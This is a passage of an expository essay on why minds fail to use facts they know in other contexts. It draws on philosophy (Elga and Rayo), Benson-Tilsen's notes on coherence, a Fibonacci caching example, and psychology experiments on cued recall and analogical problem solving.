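# Internal sharing of logical facts: why an agent can know a fact in one context and fail to use it in another

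## What it means to know a fact in one context and miss it in another

People, and other things that store information, often have a fact they can use for one task but not another. The fact may be a neighbour's name, the spelling of a word or a bit of arithmetic. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied this lapse. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety research organisation in California, used the phrase "internal sharing of logical facts" for the opposite ability in arithmetic and logic. A mind is good at this to the extent that each part uses the facts held by other parts when they would help.

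Suppose Mara is taking an oral arithmetic quiz. The examiner asks for 3 × 17, and she immediately answers 51. Ten questions later, the examiner asks whether 51 is prime, and she says yes just as quickly. She knows what "prime" means. She can explain that a prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and when the examiner asks about 15, she says it isn't prime because it is 3 × 5. If someone then says "three seventeens", she takes back her answer about 51.

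If Mara knows that 51 is divisible by 3, she should have got the second question right, since she also knows the definition of a prime. If she doesn't know it, we can't explain her first answer, because saying that three seventeens make 51 is already saying, in slightly different words, that 3 goes into 51. Whichever we assume, we predict one of her answers correctly and get the other wrong.

She plainly has the skill to get from a product to divisibility, because with 15 she took that step without noticing it. The puzzle is why she didn't do the same with 51. One could answer that "3 × 17 = 51" and "51 is divisible by 3" are different sentences, and that she knows the first without knowing the second. That may be true, but it restates the puzzle.

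We can't describe Mara as merely unsure whether 3 goes into 51 either, because she would then have hesitated, and she hesitated over neither question. Saying that she believes it and also believes the contrary doesn't distinguish her from someone who gives the opposite answers. Suppose her brother remembers 51 as a famous trick number and says straight away that it isn't prime because 3 goes into it, but then gives 3 × 17 as 41. The same description fits him equally well. The philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) make both points in *Fragmentation and information access*, using an eyewitness who picks bearded men out of police line-ups but describes a beardless man to the sketch artist.

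They also describe a case that is much closer to Mara's and involves no arithmetic. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If you ask him who lives in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and says that he knows this one, but he can't recall the name. If you ask him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. The descriptions "Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" and "Jack does not believe it" fail in the same way as the two verdicts on Mara.

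Elga and Rayo object to the last alternative, that Jack has no belief on the matter until a question gives him one. They ask what about Jack, before anyone has spoken, explains why one of the two answers comes to him so easily. If nothing does, then a description of his mind leaves out his memories, which seems a bad result. If his memory does, we still have to say which questions bring it up and which don't, which is what we wanted to understand in the first place. I find no gap in this argument as it applies to Mara.

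Her mistake is common. In the browser game "Is this prime?", players have sixty seconds to sort numbers into primes and non-primes, and the first wrong answer ends the game. cp (2026), in *10 years of the “Is this prime?” game*, analysed about 7.5 million plays after removing some 730,000 that were obviously fake. The number 51 had ended 398,789 games, more than any other number. Players who saw 51 got it wrong 41.0% of the time, compared with 18.2% for non-primes in general. In cp's comparison of 51 with 57, which is 3 × 19, players did slightly worse on 57, at 41.5%. The error rate for 51 was similar ten years earlier, at 39.5%, according to The Aperiodical's *Are you sure 51 isn't prime?* (2016).

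These numbers are limited evidence. The players were timed, and about a quarter of all attempts ended within a second, which left little time to think. Some of the remaining records surely come from scripts. Most importantly, nobody asked the players for 3 × 17. Most of them could probably have worked it out, but the game only records whether people give Mara's second answer, and her case requires both answers from the same person.

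### The terms, with Mara as the example

Mara is an *agent*, meaning that she stores information and draws on it to answer questions or choose actions. A chess program is also an agent, but a phone book is not, because it only stores information. A *context* is the task, question or cue in which an agent draws on what it has stored. The questions "What is 3 × 17?" and "Is 51 prime?" put Mara in two different contexts. Sharing 51 eggs equally among three people would be a third, and we don't know how she would do there.

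The equation 51 = 3 × 17 is a *logical fact*. It follows from definitions and axioms alone, so an agent can find it by computation, without observing anything. That Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H is an empirical fact, which Jack could only have learned from the world. Mara could quickly find the factors of 51 without any outside information. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 51 is a little over 7, so she has at most four candidates to try (2, 3, 5 and 7), and 3 works.

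She is also a *bounded agent*, one with limited time, memory and computing power, as every real agent is. Sometimes these limits fully explain a failure. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine Dr Watson with seconds to solve a logic problem that takes experienced logicians hours, while Professor Moriarty waits to set off a bomb. If Watson gets it wrong, we say that he had no time to work out the answer, not that he had it and failed to use it. Mara's case is different because she had already done the reasoning ten questions earlier.

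(Or perhaps she doesn't have the product by heart, and adds 30 and 21 whenever anyone asks. This matters less than it seems to. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from the logician Rohit Parikh: people who order a book care whether it ships quickly, and not whether the seller took it off a shelf or printed it that morning. If Mara does her sums to order, then what failed to come to mind at the second question was the idea of trying 3.)

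*Credence* is an agent's degree of confidence in a claim, as a number from 0 to 1. People have middling credences about logical matters as well as about the weather. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives the example of being more confident that the twelfth digit of pi is greater than 3 than that it is smaller, although the digit is fixed and anyone with a computer can look it up. Credences show what Mara's lapse could cost her. Suppose she has credence 0.9 in the answer she gives in each of the two contexts. She should then be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if 3 × 17 is 51 and, a few minutes later, 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if 51 is prime. Only the first ticket pays, so she has spent $1.80 to get a dollar back. A bookmaker could sell her both tickets using only arithmetic that she can do herself.

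That leaves retrieval and deduction, which are easy to confuse. *Retrieval* is recalling stored information for use in the current task, as when seeing "51" brings "three seventeens" to mind. *Deduction* is deriving a conclusion from information already retrieved, such as concluding from "three seventeens" that 51 isn't prime.

Schwarz describes a slightly longer deduction, in which he explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. In 51, the 5 stands for five tens, which equal five nines plus 5. So 51 is 45 + 5 + 1, or 45 + 6. Multiples of 9 are always divisible by 3, so 51 is divisible by 3 exactly when 6, the sum of its digits, is. Schwarz remarks that at no point could his daughter have said she hadn't known what he was telling her. He had given her no new information and had only helped her make explicit what she already knew.

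A rough way to tell whether retrieval or deduction has failed is to remind the agent of the missing piece and see whether it can then finish the task. Mara needed a reminder of only two words and finished the job without further help, so her retrieval had failed and her deduction was fine. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt", and their puzzle works the same way on most people. Nearly everyone who gets stuck can spell "dreamt", and on hearing the answer they tend to protest that they already knew it.

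Deduction can fail too, even when every step is easy. Elga and Rayo point out, in the paper that discusses Watson, that a chain of obvious steps can lead to a conclusion that is not obvious. Most mathematical proofs are like this.

### Four failures that look alike

All the examiner hears is a wrong answer, and quite different things can lie behind one.

The agent may never have stored the fact. Someone who moved into Jack's building this morning can't name the tenant of 23-H, even with hints, because they never learned the name.

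Alternatively, the agent has stored the fact, but the present cue doesn't retrieve it. Koriat (2000) mentions the familiar experience of failing to come up with an acquaintance's name, then recalling it later or recognising it in a list. Psychologists describe such a name as *available* in memory but not *accessible* at the moment, terms that go back to Tulving and Pearlstone's *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966). Jack has this problem, and Mara almost certainly does too.

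In other cases the agent retrieves the facts but doesn't combine them. Schwarz, who calls himself a poor chess player, imagines making a move that lets his opponent mate him in two. If you talked him through it afterwards, showing him the bishop's move, his only two replies and why each one loses, you would be telling him nothing new. He writes that his problem is "one of access, not ignorance". I'm not sure this is a pure example, since he may have known that the bishop could go there without having thought of it at the time, in which case retrieval failed too. A purer example would be a pupil who recites the digit rule, agrees that 5 and 1 make 6, and still calls 51 prime. Reminding the pupil of these facts doesn't help, because the pupil already has them in mind. Someone has to show the pupil how to combine them. The failure also comes in degrees, as Schwarz notes: a person may combine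 two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight.

Finally, an agent can reach the conclusion but fail to act on it. Elga and Rayo retell an example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, in which a traveller realises she has left her wallet at home and asks a friend for a loan. When the friend hands over the money, the traveller reaches for her wallet to put it in.

This section is not about the first and last of these cases. Where the agent never stored the fact, there is nothing for the rest of its mind to share. The traveller is harder to exclude, because one could describe her as having the information for the purpose of borrowing money and lacking it for the purpose of putting money away, which makes her sound a lot like Jack. Elga and Rayo allow that their way of describing Jack would also cover her behaviour. But one difference seems worth respecting. If asked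 where her wallet is, even with her hand halfway to her pocket, the traveller will say that it's at home, because her hand is moving out of habit. Mara sincerely gives the wrong answer when the examiner asks her directly.

Mara's case is hard to explain in theory because, in the usual models, an agent has a single body of belief that is closed under logic, so the agent also believes whatever follows from its beliefs (logical omniscience). On such a model, anyone who knows what a prime is and that 3 × 17 is 51 also knows in every context that 51 is not prime, so her second answer is impossible.

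## Internal sharing of logical facts, as discussed at MIRI

There is little written record of the phrase "internal sharing of logical facts". In *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt (2022), recalled that people around MIRI had talked about the concept "a bit" a few years earlier. He shortened it to ISOLF but didn't define it. He then turned to the wider question of how far a mind connects its elements with one another, or translates between them, when that would be useful. By elements he means things like skills, concepts and pieces of knowledge, so a logical fact is only one kind of element.

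No formal definition seems to have been published. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explains why the organisation would share less of its research by default from then on. That could be why there is no published definition, but this is a guess, and the idea may never have developed far enough to need one. Benson-Tilsen told a reader who found his essay abrupt that these pieces are closer to research notes than to exposition.

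The wider idea also appears in *Mentality*, a set of unsigned notes on what makes something a mind. There, "internal sharing of elements" means roughly that any part of the mind could access and use any element, which requires the parts to have a common language or something close to one. Benson-Tilsen's standard is instead whether the mind actually makes the connections that would help.

His phrase "when that would be useful" leaves most of the difficulty unresolved. Mara would gain nothing if 3 × 17 = 51 came to mind while she tied her shoes. If every product she had ever learned came to mind at every question, she would do worse at the quiz. A definition would have to specify which connections are worth making, for which tasks, and with how much effort, and nobody around MIRI seems to have written one down.

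### What the examples cover

Suppose you're holding a 30-centimetre rod that looks the same at both ends but has lead inside one of them. Your fingers keep adjusting their grip to stop the heavy end from swinging down and the rod from slipping. Then you lay the rod on a table and push the heavy end 10 centimetres out over the edge. From its looks, you'd expect the rod to balance at its middle, which is still 5 centimetres in from the edge. But it balances 8 centimetres from the heavy end, which is 2 centimetres past the edge, so it falls.

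The example is Benson-Tilsen's, except for the measurements. He comments that such a mind "can't be accurately summarized either as knowing or not knowing" that the weight is uneven. Elga and Rayo reached the same conclusion about Jack and his neighbour. The fact here isn't a logical one, because nobody could compute where the lead is without handling the rod, but the mind still uses the fact in one context and not in another, as Mara did.

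This is a failure of sharing only if the agent remembers something about the weight after letting go of the rod. The fingers might merely respond to each small slip and leave no memory of the weight, in which case the example belongs with facts that the agent never stored. Most people who have just put down a lopsided object could probably say which end was heavier, so the example likely works as he intends, though it is an imagined case and not an experiment.

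Benson-Tilsen's mathematical example uses linear maps, which move the points of the plane in a regular way, for instance by stretching, turning or slanting the whole plane around a fixed centre. Many people can picture how to undo such a map, for example by squeezing the plane after a stretch or turning it anticlockwise after a clockwise turn. He asks whether someone who can picture this will also know how to compute the solution of a linear equation.

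The left-hand sides of the equations x + y = 5 and y = 2 describe a map that sends each point (x, y) to (x + y, y). Every point keeps its height and slides to the right by a distance equal to its height. The Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute uses the same map as a worked example in its teaching notes, and by the rule given there, a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) becomes a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). As 3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra* explains, solving the equations means finding the point that the map sends to (5, 2). Sliding (5, 2) back to the left by its height, 2, gives (3, 2), so x = 3 and y = 2.

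A student can solve this without the picture by substituting 2 for y to get x = 3, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the student has connected the two skills. A pair such as x + y = 5 and 2x + 2y = 7 would be a better test. Here the map sends the whole plane onto a line on which the second number is always twice the first. The point (5, 7) isn't on that line, so no point maps to it and the equations have no solution. A student who only manipulates symbols will reach the contradiction 10 = 7 and may suspect a slip, while one who pictures the map will understand why it happened.

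Two words were enough for Mara because the multiplication question and the prime question were both about whole numbers, and she knew how they were related. This student doesn't see that the equations describe a slant, so "Try undoing the slant" doesn't help. The student can work with pictures and with symbols, but needs a way to translate between them.

Benson-Tilsen's remaining examples include toddlers who try to get into toy cars, a behaviour that psychologists have studied in experiments, and two cases from biology. When the immune system has found an effective antibody against a germ, the body in some sense has information about the germ's shape, but the person doesn't become able to smell it. Nobody is born knowing what a spleen is or what the heart's mitral valve does, yet as an embryo grows, genes switch one another on and off, signalling molecules spread through the tissue, and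 both form in the right places. So the genome contains a kind of map of the body, but growing cells use it, and almost none of it reaches the brain in a form that could help answer a question about anatomy. Benson-Tilsen allows that a little reaches the brain indirectly, as when the part that controls movement becomes wired to the muscles, but that process relies on the muscles being there to connect to.

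The wide version of the idea is weakest here. No reminder, however long, could get a newborn to tell you about its spleen. One could also object that the genome isn't part of the mind, so the mind never had the information, like the newcomer to Jack's building. The example does show that information can guide one process in great detail and be useless for every other. But if it counts as poor sharing in the same sense as Mara's lapse, the phrase explains little about why she lapsed.

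### Waste avoided and abilities gained

The 2022 essay is mainly about coherence, and Benson-Tilsen describes two kinds. Counting-down coherence starts from a perfectly efficient agent and subtracts for every fault. Faults include making trades that leave the agent worse off, pushing and pulling a door handle at the same time, leaving a $20 bill on the pavement, and acting sometimes as though a claim is true and sometimes as though it's false, as Mara did. By this measure, her lapse cost her the 80 cents she lost on the bookmaker's tickets.

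Counting-up coherence measures what a mind has gained over a rock, which can do nothing. It depends on which elements the mind has and how well they work together. For example, two hands moving a heavy object have to push at the same moment and in the same direction, or their efforts cancel out. Similarly, a construction crew's trenches and crossbeams are no use as a home until later work turns them into one.

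Internal sharing belongs to both, because a single connection can protect an agent from losing bets and let it solve new problems. Once Mara connects 51 with 3 × 17, the bookmaker can no longer sell her the losing pair of tickets. She can also work out things she couldn't before, such as that 51/68 is 3/4, since 68 is 4 × 17.

Refusing every bet on arithmetic would not give Mara counting-down coherence while her arithmetic stayed patchy. The bookmaker would get nothing out of her, but that is only one item on Benson-Tilsen's list. Missed opportunities are another, and she would be passing up bets she could have won. He can therefore restate counting-down coherence as the absence of missed opportunities for the other kind of coherence. He also expects a mind that keeps gaining abilities to look less and less wasteful from outside, because an onlooker will find fewer errors to point out.

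He compares a young mind to an octopus whose tentacles each deal with their own surroundings and communicate only when a larger task requires it, though he warns that such an octopus may exist only in popular science. As the mind grows, it draws analogies that carry skills and beliefs from one context into another, and he regards these analogies as the forerunners of internal sharing. This is plausible as a description of how people learn mathematics, but it doesn't predict which analogies a mind will draw, so it can't explain why Mara saw through 15 and not 51.

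Deduction comes between the two kinds of coherence in his scheme. A mind gains something when it invents a hypothesis, and it avoids a waste when it shifts its confidence from a worse hypothesis to a better one. To make that shift, it must first deduce what each hypothesis predicts. (The predictions also have to be about the same things, a point he makes with the traders of logical induction.) The deduced predictions then have to get from the part of the mind that worked them out to the part that weighs the hypotheses. So sharing is necessary for ordinary learning from evidence as well as for catching contradictions in a quiz.

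What counts as waste depends on which alternatives we allow. Benson-Tilsen makes this point about evolution, but it also applies to sharing. Evolution is very good at finding single mutations that help, but very bad at making changes that need a whole redesign. For example, the giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs from the head down the neck, around the arteries near the heart and all the way back up, and no likely mutation will give it the short route. A designer free to rewrite the genome could fix the nerve, and could perhaps also build an anatomical atlas into every newborn. The brain's lack of access to the information in the genome is an enormous waste compared with what that designer could do, though it may be no waste at all compared with what small mutations can do. Mara's lapse looks bad by either standard, since she only had to try dividing by 3.

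### Connections that are possible and connections that are made

A mind may fail to connect two elements because it has no way to do so, or because it has a way and doesn't use it. Benson-Tilsen later separated these cases with the terms explicitness and coherence. An element is explicit to the extent that the mind can relate it to other elements when that would be suitable, while coherence depends on whether the mind actually makes those connections. Compiling an index, for example, makes it feasible to find answers that were out of reach before, but doesn't itself answer any question. His third term, possession, concerns a single element. A mind possesses an element to the extent that it can do the tasks that the element would enable in some mind.

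In these terms, Mara's knowledge of the product was fairly explicit, since the slightest reminder let her use it, but she had not actually made the connection. She could use the product when multiplying, but much less readily when recognising primes.

One of his own examples is harder to describe in these terms. When he made up his computer password, he could say it aloud easily but had to type it slowly. After long practice, he can type the same password without thinking but finds it much harder to say. For the task of logging in, he has possessed the password all along and has become quicker, but he has become worse at the task of telling it to someone.

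Is the connection between his fingers and his voice missing or just unused? He could presumably type the password into a blank document and read it off the screen, so the connection is possible if he has a keyboard and a few seconds. Without a keyboard, he might recover the password by moving his fingers on a table, or he might not recover it at all. Benson-Tilsen answers that explicitness comes in degrees and that the password has become less explicit. That seems right, but he gives no unit for the degrees, so we can't say whether Mara's product was more or less explicit than his password, or how much effort a connection may take before it stops counting as possible.

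The password is also an exception to his proposed tendency that making an element available in one way usually makes it available in others. Practice improved one way of accessing it while the other decayed. A single exception doesn't refute a tendency, and writing a thing down or finding a word for it probably does help in several ways at once. But the exceptions are relevant to explaining lapses like Mara's.

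His example from programming supports the distinctions better. Suppose a shop's software has a function that calculates postage from a parcel's weight. The shop starts selling abroad, and a programmer adds the foreign rates to the same function, which now needs a country as well as a weight. The software has gained coherence because it can do something new. But the weight rule, though still there, is less explicit, because a colleague who wants only that rule can no longer call it separately and has to read through more code to find out that most of it has nothing to do with countries.

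Now suppose the colleague splits the function into a weight rule and a country surcharge without changing a single price. The software does exactly the tasks it did before, so possession is the same, but the weight rule is ready for use in programs that nobody has written yet. Explicitness can therefore fall while coherence rises, and rise while possession stays put. The terms do pick out different things. (They aren't wholly independent, because a connection that the mind makes must have been possible.)

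They are less sharp than one would like for Mara's puzzle. Benson-Tilsen counts both a word on the tip of the tongue and an undrawn conclusion as inexplicit, such as that Bob is unmarried when one has said only that he's a bachelor. This groups failures of retrieval with failures of deduction, although one can usually tell them apart by giving a reminder. He does treat access, which is close to retrieval, as a special case in which the elements stay the same and only the lines of communication between them change. Jack needs only a better line to his neighbour's name, but the student with the equations needs to rework a picture into a rule about numbers.

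MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related distinction between connected and merely stored knowledge much earlier. In *Truly Part Of You* (2007), he recommended asking how you would regenerate a piece of knowledge if you lost it. Mara passes this test because she could recover 51 = 3 × 17 by trying small divisors. So a fact can be well connected in his sense and still not come up when she needs it.

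### A function that remembers its answers

A dozen lines of code are enough to give a formal example of internal sharing. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a post about what it means for a decision-maker to be consistent, begins with the Fibonacci numbers, defined by fib(0) = 1, fib(1) = 1, and fib(n) = fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2) for larger n. The sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. A program that follows this definition literally finds fib(30) by calling itself to find fib(29) and fib(28). Each of those calls makes two more, and so on until every branch reaches fib(0) or fib(1).

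This gives the right answer, 1,346,269, but it takes 2,692,537 calls. Every branch ends in a call that returns 1, and the program adds up these ones to get its answer, so 1,346,269 calls are at the ends of branches. Adding up that many ones takes 1,346,268 additions, and each addition happens in its own call. Most of the calls repeat earlier work. The program computes fib(10), for instance, 10,946 separate times, because no branch uses what another has already computed.

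The remedy is a cache, a table in which the program saves each result under its number. Before calculating fib(n), the program checks the table for an entry under n. It uses the entry if there is one, and otherwise calculates fib(n) and saves the result. Now it computes each of the 31 values from fib(0) to fib(30) only once. It makes 59 calls, 28 of which only look up the answer.

| Finding fib(30) | Without a cache | With a cache |
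|---|---:|---:|
| Calls to the function | 2,692,537 | 59 |
| Calls that compute fib(10) | 10,946 | 1 |
| Calls answered from the table | 0 | 28 |

Both programs contain the same definition and give the same answer. They differ only in whether a result from one branch is available to the others, so comparing them isolates the effect of sharing. People face the same choice between storing a result and recalculating it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post never memorised the nine times table as a child, because he had noticed that 9 × 8 is 70 + 2 and that the other products follow the same pattern. He says he is still slightly slower with nines, and that skipping the memorisation was worth it when he was eight but isn't today.

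*Coherence of Caches and Agents* calls a cache coherent when all its local conditions hold. Here, the conditions are that for every n above 1, the entry for n equals the sum of the entries for n − 1 and n − 2. If the table has 5 under 4, 8 under 5 and 11 under 6, those three entries are enough to reveal an error, since 5 + 8 is 13. (The post's own example has 3, 5 and 11 because it numbers the sequence from one place further along.) If all the conditions hold and the first two entries are both 1, then every entry in the table is correct. A table that began 2, 2, 4, 6 could also meet every condition, but all its entries would be wrong.

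Sharing spreads mistakes as well as facts. If the faulty 11 is in the table before the program has calculated any larger entries, the program will use it to calculate fib(7), then use that result for fib(8), and so on. The error grows from 2 at fib(6) to 150,050 at fib(30). Checking whether each entry is the sum of the previous two would reveal a fault only at fib(6), because every later entry is added correctly. The program without a cache has no stored entry to corrupt, so an agent whose parts share everything has more reason to check what it stores. A person could detect the fault from three entries in the table, but the program uses the 11 without checking it.

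The post then extends the idea to an agent making choices. The agent starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it into one that scores well. At each turn it can:

- double the number if 5 divides it, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it's even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

A move that would take the number outside the range does nothing. The agent can store the best score attainable from each number at each turn instead of exploring every sequence of moves. From 23 it can reach 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the stored value for 23 should equal the largest value stored for those four numbers at the next turn. This condition doesn't depend on the final scores. If all such conditions hold and the values for the last turn match the actual scores, the agent gets the best possible result by always moving to the reachable number with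 the highest stored value.

A faulty entry in this table makes the agent fail only in some contexts. If the value stored for 25 is far too high, the agent will step from 23 to 25 when it should have gone elsewhere, but it will play perfectly in games that never come near 25. Mara's failure is somewhat similar, since she is reliable on 15 and wrong on 51, but it came from not using a true fact she knew rather than from relying on a false one.

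The cache can't represent Mara's trouble because the programmer has already decided where the program looks. It saves the result of fib(10) under 10 and looks there whenever it needs that result. Mara's memory might be like a table with 51 saved under "3 × 17". She would find the entry when asked for 3 × 17, but not when asked whether 51 is prime, because nothing is saved under 51. Someone who foresaw the question about primes could fix this by adding a second table with 3 × 17 saved under 51.

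The gap appears even between two programs that both have caches. Suppose another part of the same software counts the ways to climb 30 stairs, taking one or two at a time. The last step starts either one or two stairs below the top, so the count for 30 is the sum of the counts for 29 and 28. There is one way to climb one stair, and there are two ways to climb two, so the answer is fib(30) again. If the programmer gave the staircase function its own table, the software will compute all the values again, even though the finished list is already in memory under another name. To use that list, someone has to notice that the two problems are the same, which neither cache helps with.

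*Mentality* suggests a market for this missing part. Broadcasting an element to the whole mind might sometimes be useful, but a market could decide more specifically where each element should go. The parts of the mind that put elements forward would bet on which elements to offer and where to send them. The notes don't explain how the mind would settle these bets.

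## Experiments on knowledge that is stored but not used

A psychologist can't print out the contents of a person's memory the way a programmer can print the Fibonacci list to check that it is stored. When someone fails to produce a word or a solution, the psychologist needs another way to show that the knowledge was there at the time, usually by changing the question and keeping everything else the same.

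### Words that come back with a cue

Tulving and Pearlstone tested the recall of 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students listened to a tape of nouns grouped under category names, such as cow and rat under "four-footed animals" and bomb and cannon under "weapons". They knew they would have to remember the nouns but not the category names. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 nouns, with one, two or four per category. Afterward, half the students in each class got a booklet of numbered blank lines, and the other half got one that also had the category names printed beside the blanks.

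Both halves of each class had heard the same tape without knowing which booklet to expect, so they should have stored about the same number of words. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled about 35 words, and the others recalled fewer than 16. The names helped less on shorter lists and on lists with several words per category. For 12 words in three categories, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

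Some of the advantage could come from guessing, since anyone who reads "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering the tape. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on a list of 24 words in six categories, where the category names gave their smallest reliable advantage. Students given the names wrote down an average of 3.1 more words, right or wrong. Based on norms for the words people think of in each category, they estimated that a guess would match a listed word about 5% of the time. Even if all 3.1 extra words were guesses, they would add less than 0.2 of a correct word, while the actual advantage was 1.7 correct words.

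Every student then took a second test with the category names. On every list except the one with 12 words in three categories, the students who had started with blank lines recalled more than on their first test, including words they had missed a few minutes earlier. This is closer to Mara's case than a comparison between groups, because the same person fails and then succeeds. These students still didn't catch up with those who had seen the names from the start. Tulving and Pearlstone didn't analyse the second test further, because they couldn't tell how the first attempt had affected what was in memory.

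The category names helped students remember categories they would otherwise have skipped, but didn't help them remember more words from the categories they did recall. On lists with more than one word per category, students who remembered anything from a category remembered an average of 2.32 of its words, with or without the names. A person can apparently miss a whole group of memories because nothing in the question reminds them of it.

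A cue also has to match how people learned the word. If they learn a word alongside a weakly related one, seeing the related word later helps them recall it. The word's closest everyday associate helps no more than having no cue if they didn't see it during learning. Access can also vary when the cue stays the same. Koriat describes a 1967 experiment in which Tulving had people study a list and then tested their recall three times. Only about half of the words came back on all three tests.

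These people only had to recall what they had learned, such as "cannon", so any failure must lie in storage or retrieval. The cues show that much of the failure lay in retrieval. Mara had to recall a product and also see what it implied about a different question. Experiments on analogies come closer to her task.

### A general, a tumour and a hint

In 1945, the psychologist Karl Duncker described the "radiation problem", in which a doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and can't operate. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The best-known answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they all meet at the tumour at once. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found this answer, and he had prompted both.

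In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) wrote a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress with many roads leading to it. He needs his whole army for the attack, but the ruler has mined the roads so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all arrive together.

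In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two unrelated ones for what they took to be a memory test. After a few minutes' break, they tried to solve the radiation problem. For 12 of them, the instructions included an extra sentence saying that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint.

| What the students had | Students | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---:|---:|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
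| Story in memory, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Story in memory, with hint | 12 | 92% |

The first row comes from another experiment in the same paper, with different students. The other two groups are small, but a difference as large as 11 out of 12 against 3 out of 15 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 20% is probably too high, because two of those three students gave only part of the solution and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Perhaps only one student in fifteen made the connection unaided. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students with the hint did significantly better.

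The hint doesn't mention fortresses, roads or dividing anything, or identify which of the three stories to use. A student who reads it has to match the general with the doctor and the army with the rays, then work out what splitting up an army would mean for rays. If the students without the hint had been unable to do this reasoning, the hint wouldn't have helped them. They hadn't forgotten the story either. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 statements, and these students had recalled 33.5 of them on average, compared with 32.1 in the group with the hint. All 27 had recalled that the roads ran outward like spokes on a wheel, a detail that students in these experiments often mentioned as important. Their failure was one of retrieval, because they didn't turn to the story when working on the problem.

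Novick and Holyoak (1991) offer a reason why this step is hard. The features people notice in a new problem serve as cues to problems they have met before. Someone reading about the doctor notices a tumour, a ray and healthy tissue, none of which appears in the story about the general. The two share only their structure, and a student has to think about each in fairly abstract terms to see it.

Gick and Holyoak's last experiment provides evidence against the idea that the hint works by telling students there is a good answer to find, which makes them try harder. Ten students memorised a story about identical twins, which has nothing to do with converging forces, and then went through the same steps, including the hint to use the story. One had found the converging rays before reading anything. None of the other nine found them, before or after the hint.

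The same experiment makes it less clear what we should count as retrieval. Twenty other students worked on the radiation problem for ten minutes, then memorised the general's story and wrote it out, and then went back to the problem. Only 35% then found the converging rays, and another 30% found them after the hint. The students who missed the solution at first could easily recall the story, since they had just written it down, but they didn't notice that it had anything to do with the doctor.

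Gick and Holyoak treat noticing an analogy as part of retrieving it, and that is the sense of retrieval that matters for Mara. But a hint can then both bring back a memory and show that it's relevant, and these experiments can't always separate the two effects.

Other evidence suggests that people do sometimes benefit from a clue they come across after getting stuck. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave participants insight problems and later let them encounter relevant information without saying that it was relevant. Participants were more successful after these clues than they themselves usually were after unrelated tasks. So the 35% in Gick and Holyoak's experiment may reflect their particular story and problem as much as a general limit.

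### When people have the story and still can't use it

In their second experiment, Gick and Holyoak let students reread the story at any time and told them that it might help, which removed most of the retrieval from the task. Of the students who read about the attack on the fortress, 76% proposed the converging rays in full or in part. Others read about a general who has to stage a parade visible throughout the country. He also splits his troops and sends them down all the roads at once, in a paragraph that matches the fortress story almost word for word, but only 49% of these students proposed the converging rays.

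Both groups' stories described the same manoeuvre, and separate groups of raters judged the two stories about equally likely to suggest the solution. The parade story was harder to apply because less of it corresponds to the doctor's problem. The general isn't trying to overcome anything, and it hardly matters that his troops meet at the fortress. The difference remains when the students have the story on the page, which is good evidence that they have trouble combining information.

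A third version of the story shows how hard it can be to tell a failure to retrieve a fact from a failure to combine facts. Ten students in the first experiment read about a general who finds one road without mines and sends his whole army down it. The corresponding answer is to send a strong ray down the oesophagus, the tube from the throat to the stomach. Seven of the ten reached at least the general idea, four of them only after a prompt to use the story. One student matched the fortress with the tumour and the mined roads with the healthy tissue, and correctly concluded that the doctor needed one safe route. But she couldn't think of one, because she assumed that any path through the body would pass through tissue. She surely knew about the oesophagus but didn't think of it, so what seems to be a failure to combine facts was also a second failure of retrieval.

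People don't reliably reuse even the solutions they have invented themselves. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students how the general could take the fortress, and 22 of them thought of sending small groups down different roads. All 45 then tried the radiation problem. They knew the first problem might help, and they could look back at their answers. Nine of the 22 (41%) proposed converging rays, compared with 3 of the other 23 (13%). So 13 students had written down the right idea and didn't carry it over. Students had usually proposed about three plans for the general, so some of the 13 may never have tried this one on the radiation problem. Others may have tried it and not seen how to divide a ray.

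Using a stored idea also reduced the number of other ideas students proposed. In the second experiment, students with the attack story made 1.17 other proposals on average, compared with 2.12 among those with no story. For example, 28% of the students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2% of those with the attack story did. Perhaps they saw no need for another answer once they had a good one. But an agent that always follows the first connection it makes could miss a better one.

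### Two stories, and a week's delay

If students overlook the story because its details hide its structure, then teaching them the structure should help. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tried to teach it with a single story, by having students summarise the story or by giving them the principle in words or as a diagram. According to Needham and Begg (1991), students still rarely applied the principle unprompted, even when the experimenter had stated it. Students did better when they read two stories and wrote down what the stories had in common. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw many buckets of water at once. Students whose descriptions captured more of the shared solution were more likely to solve the radiation problem.

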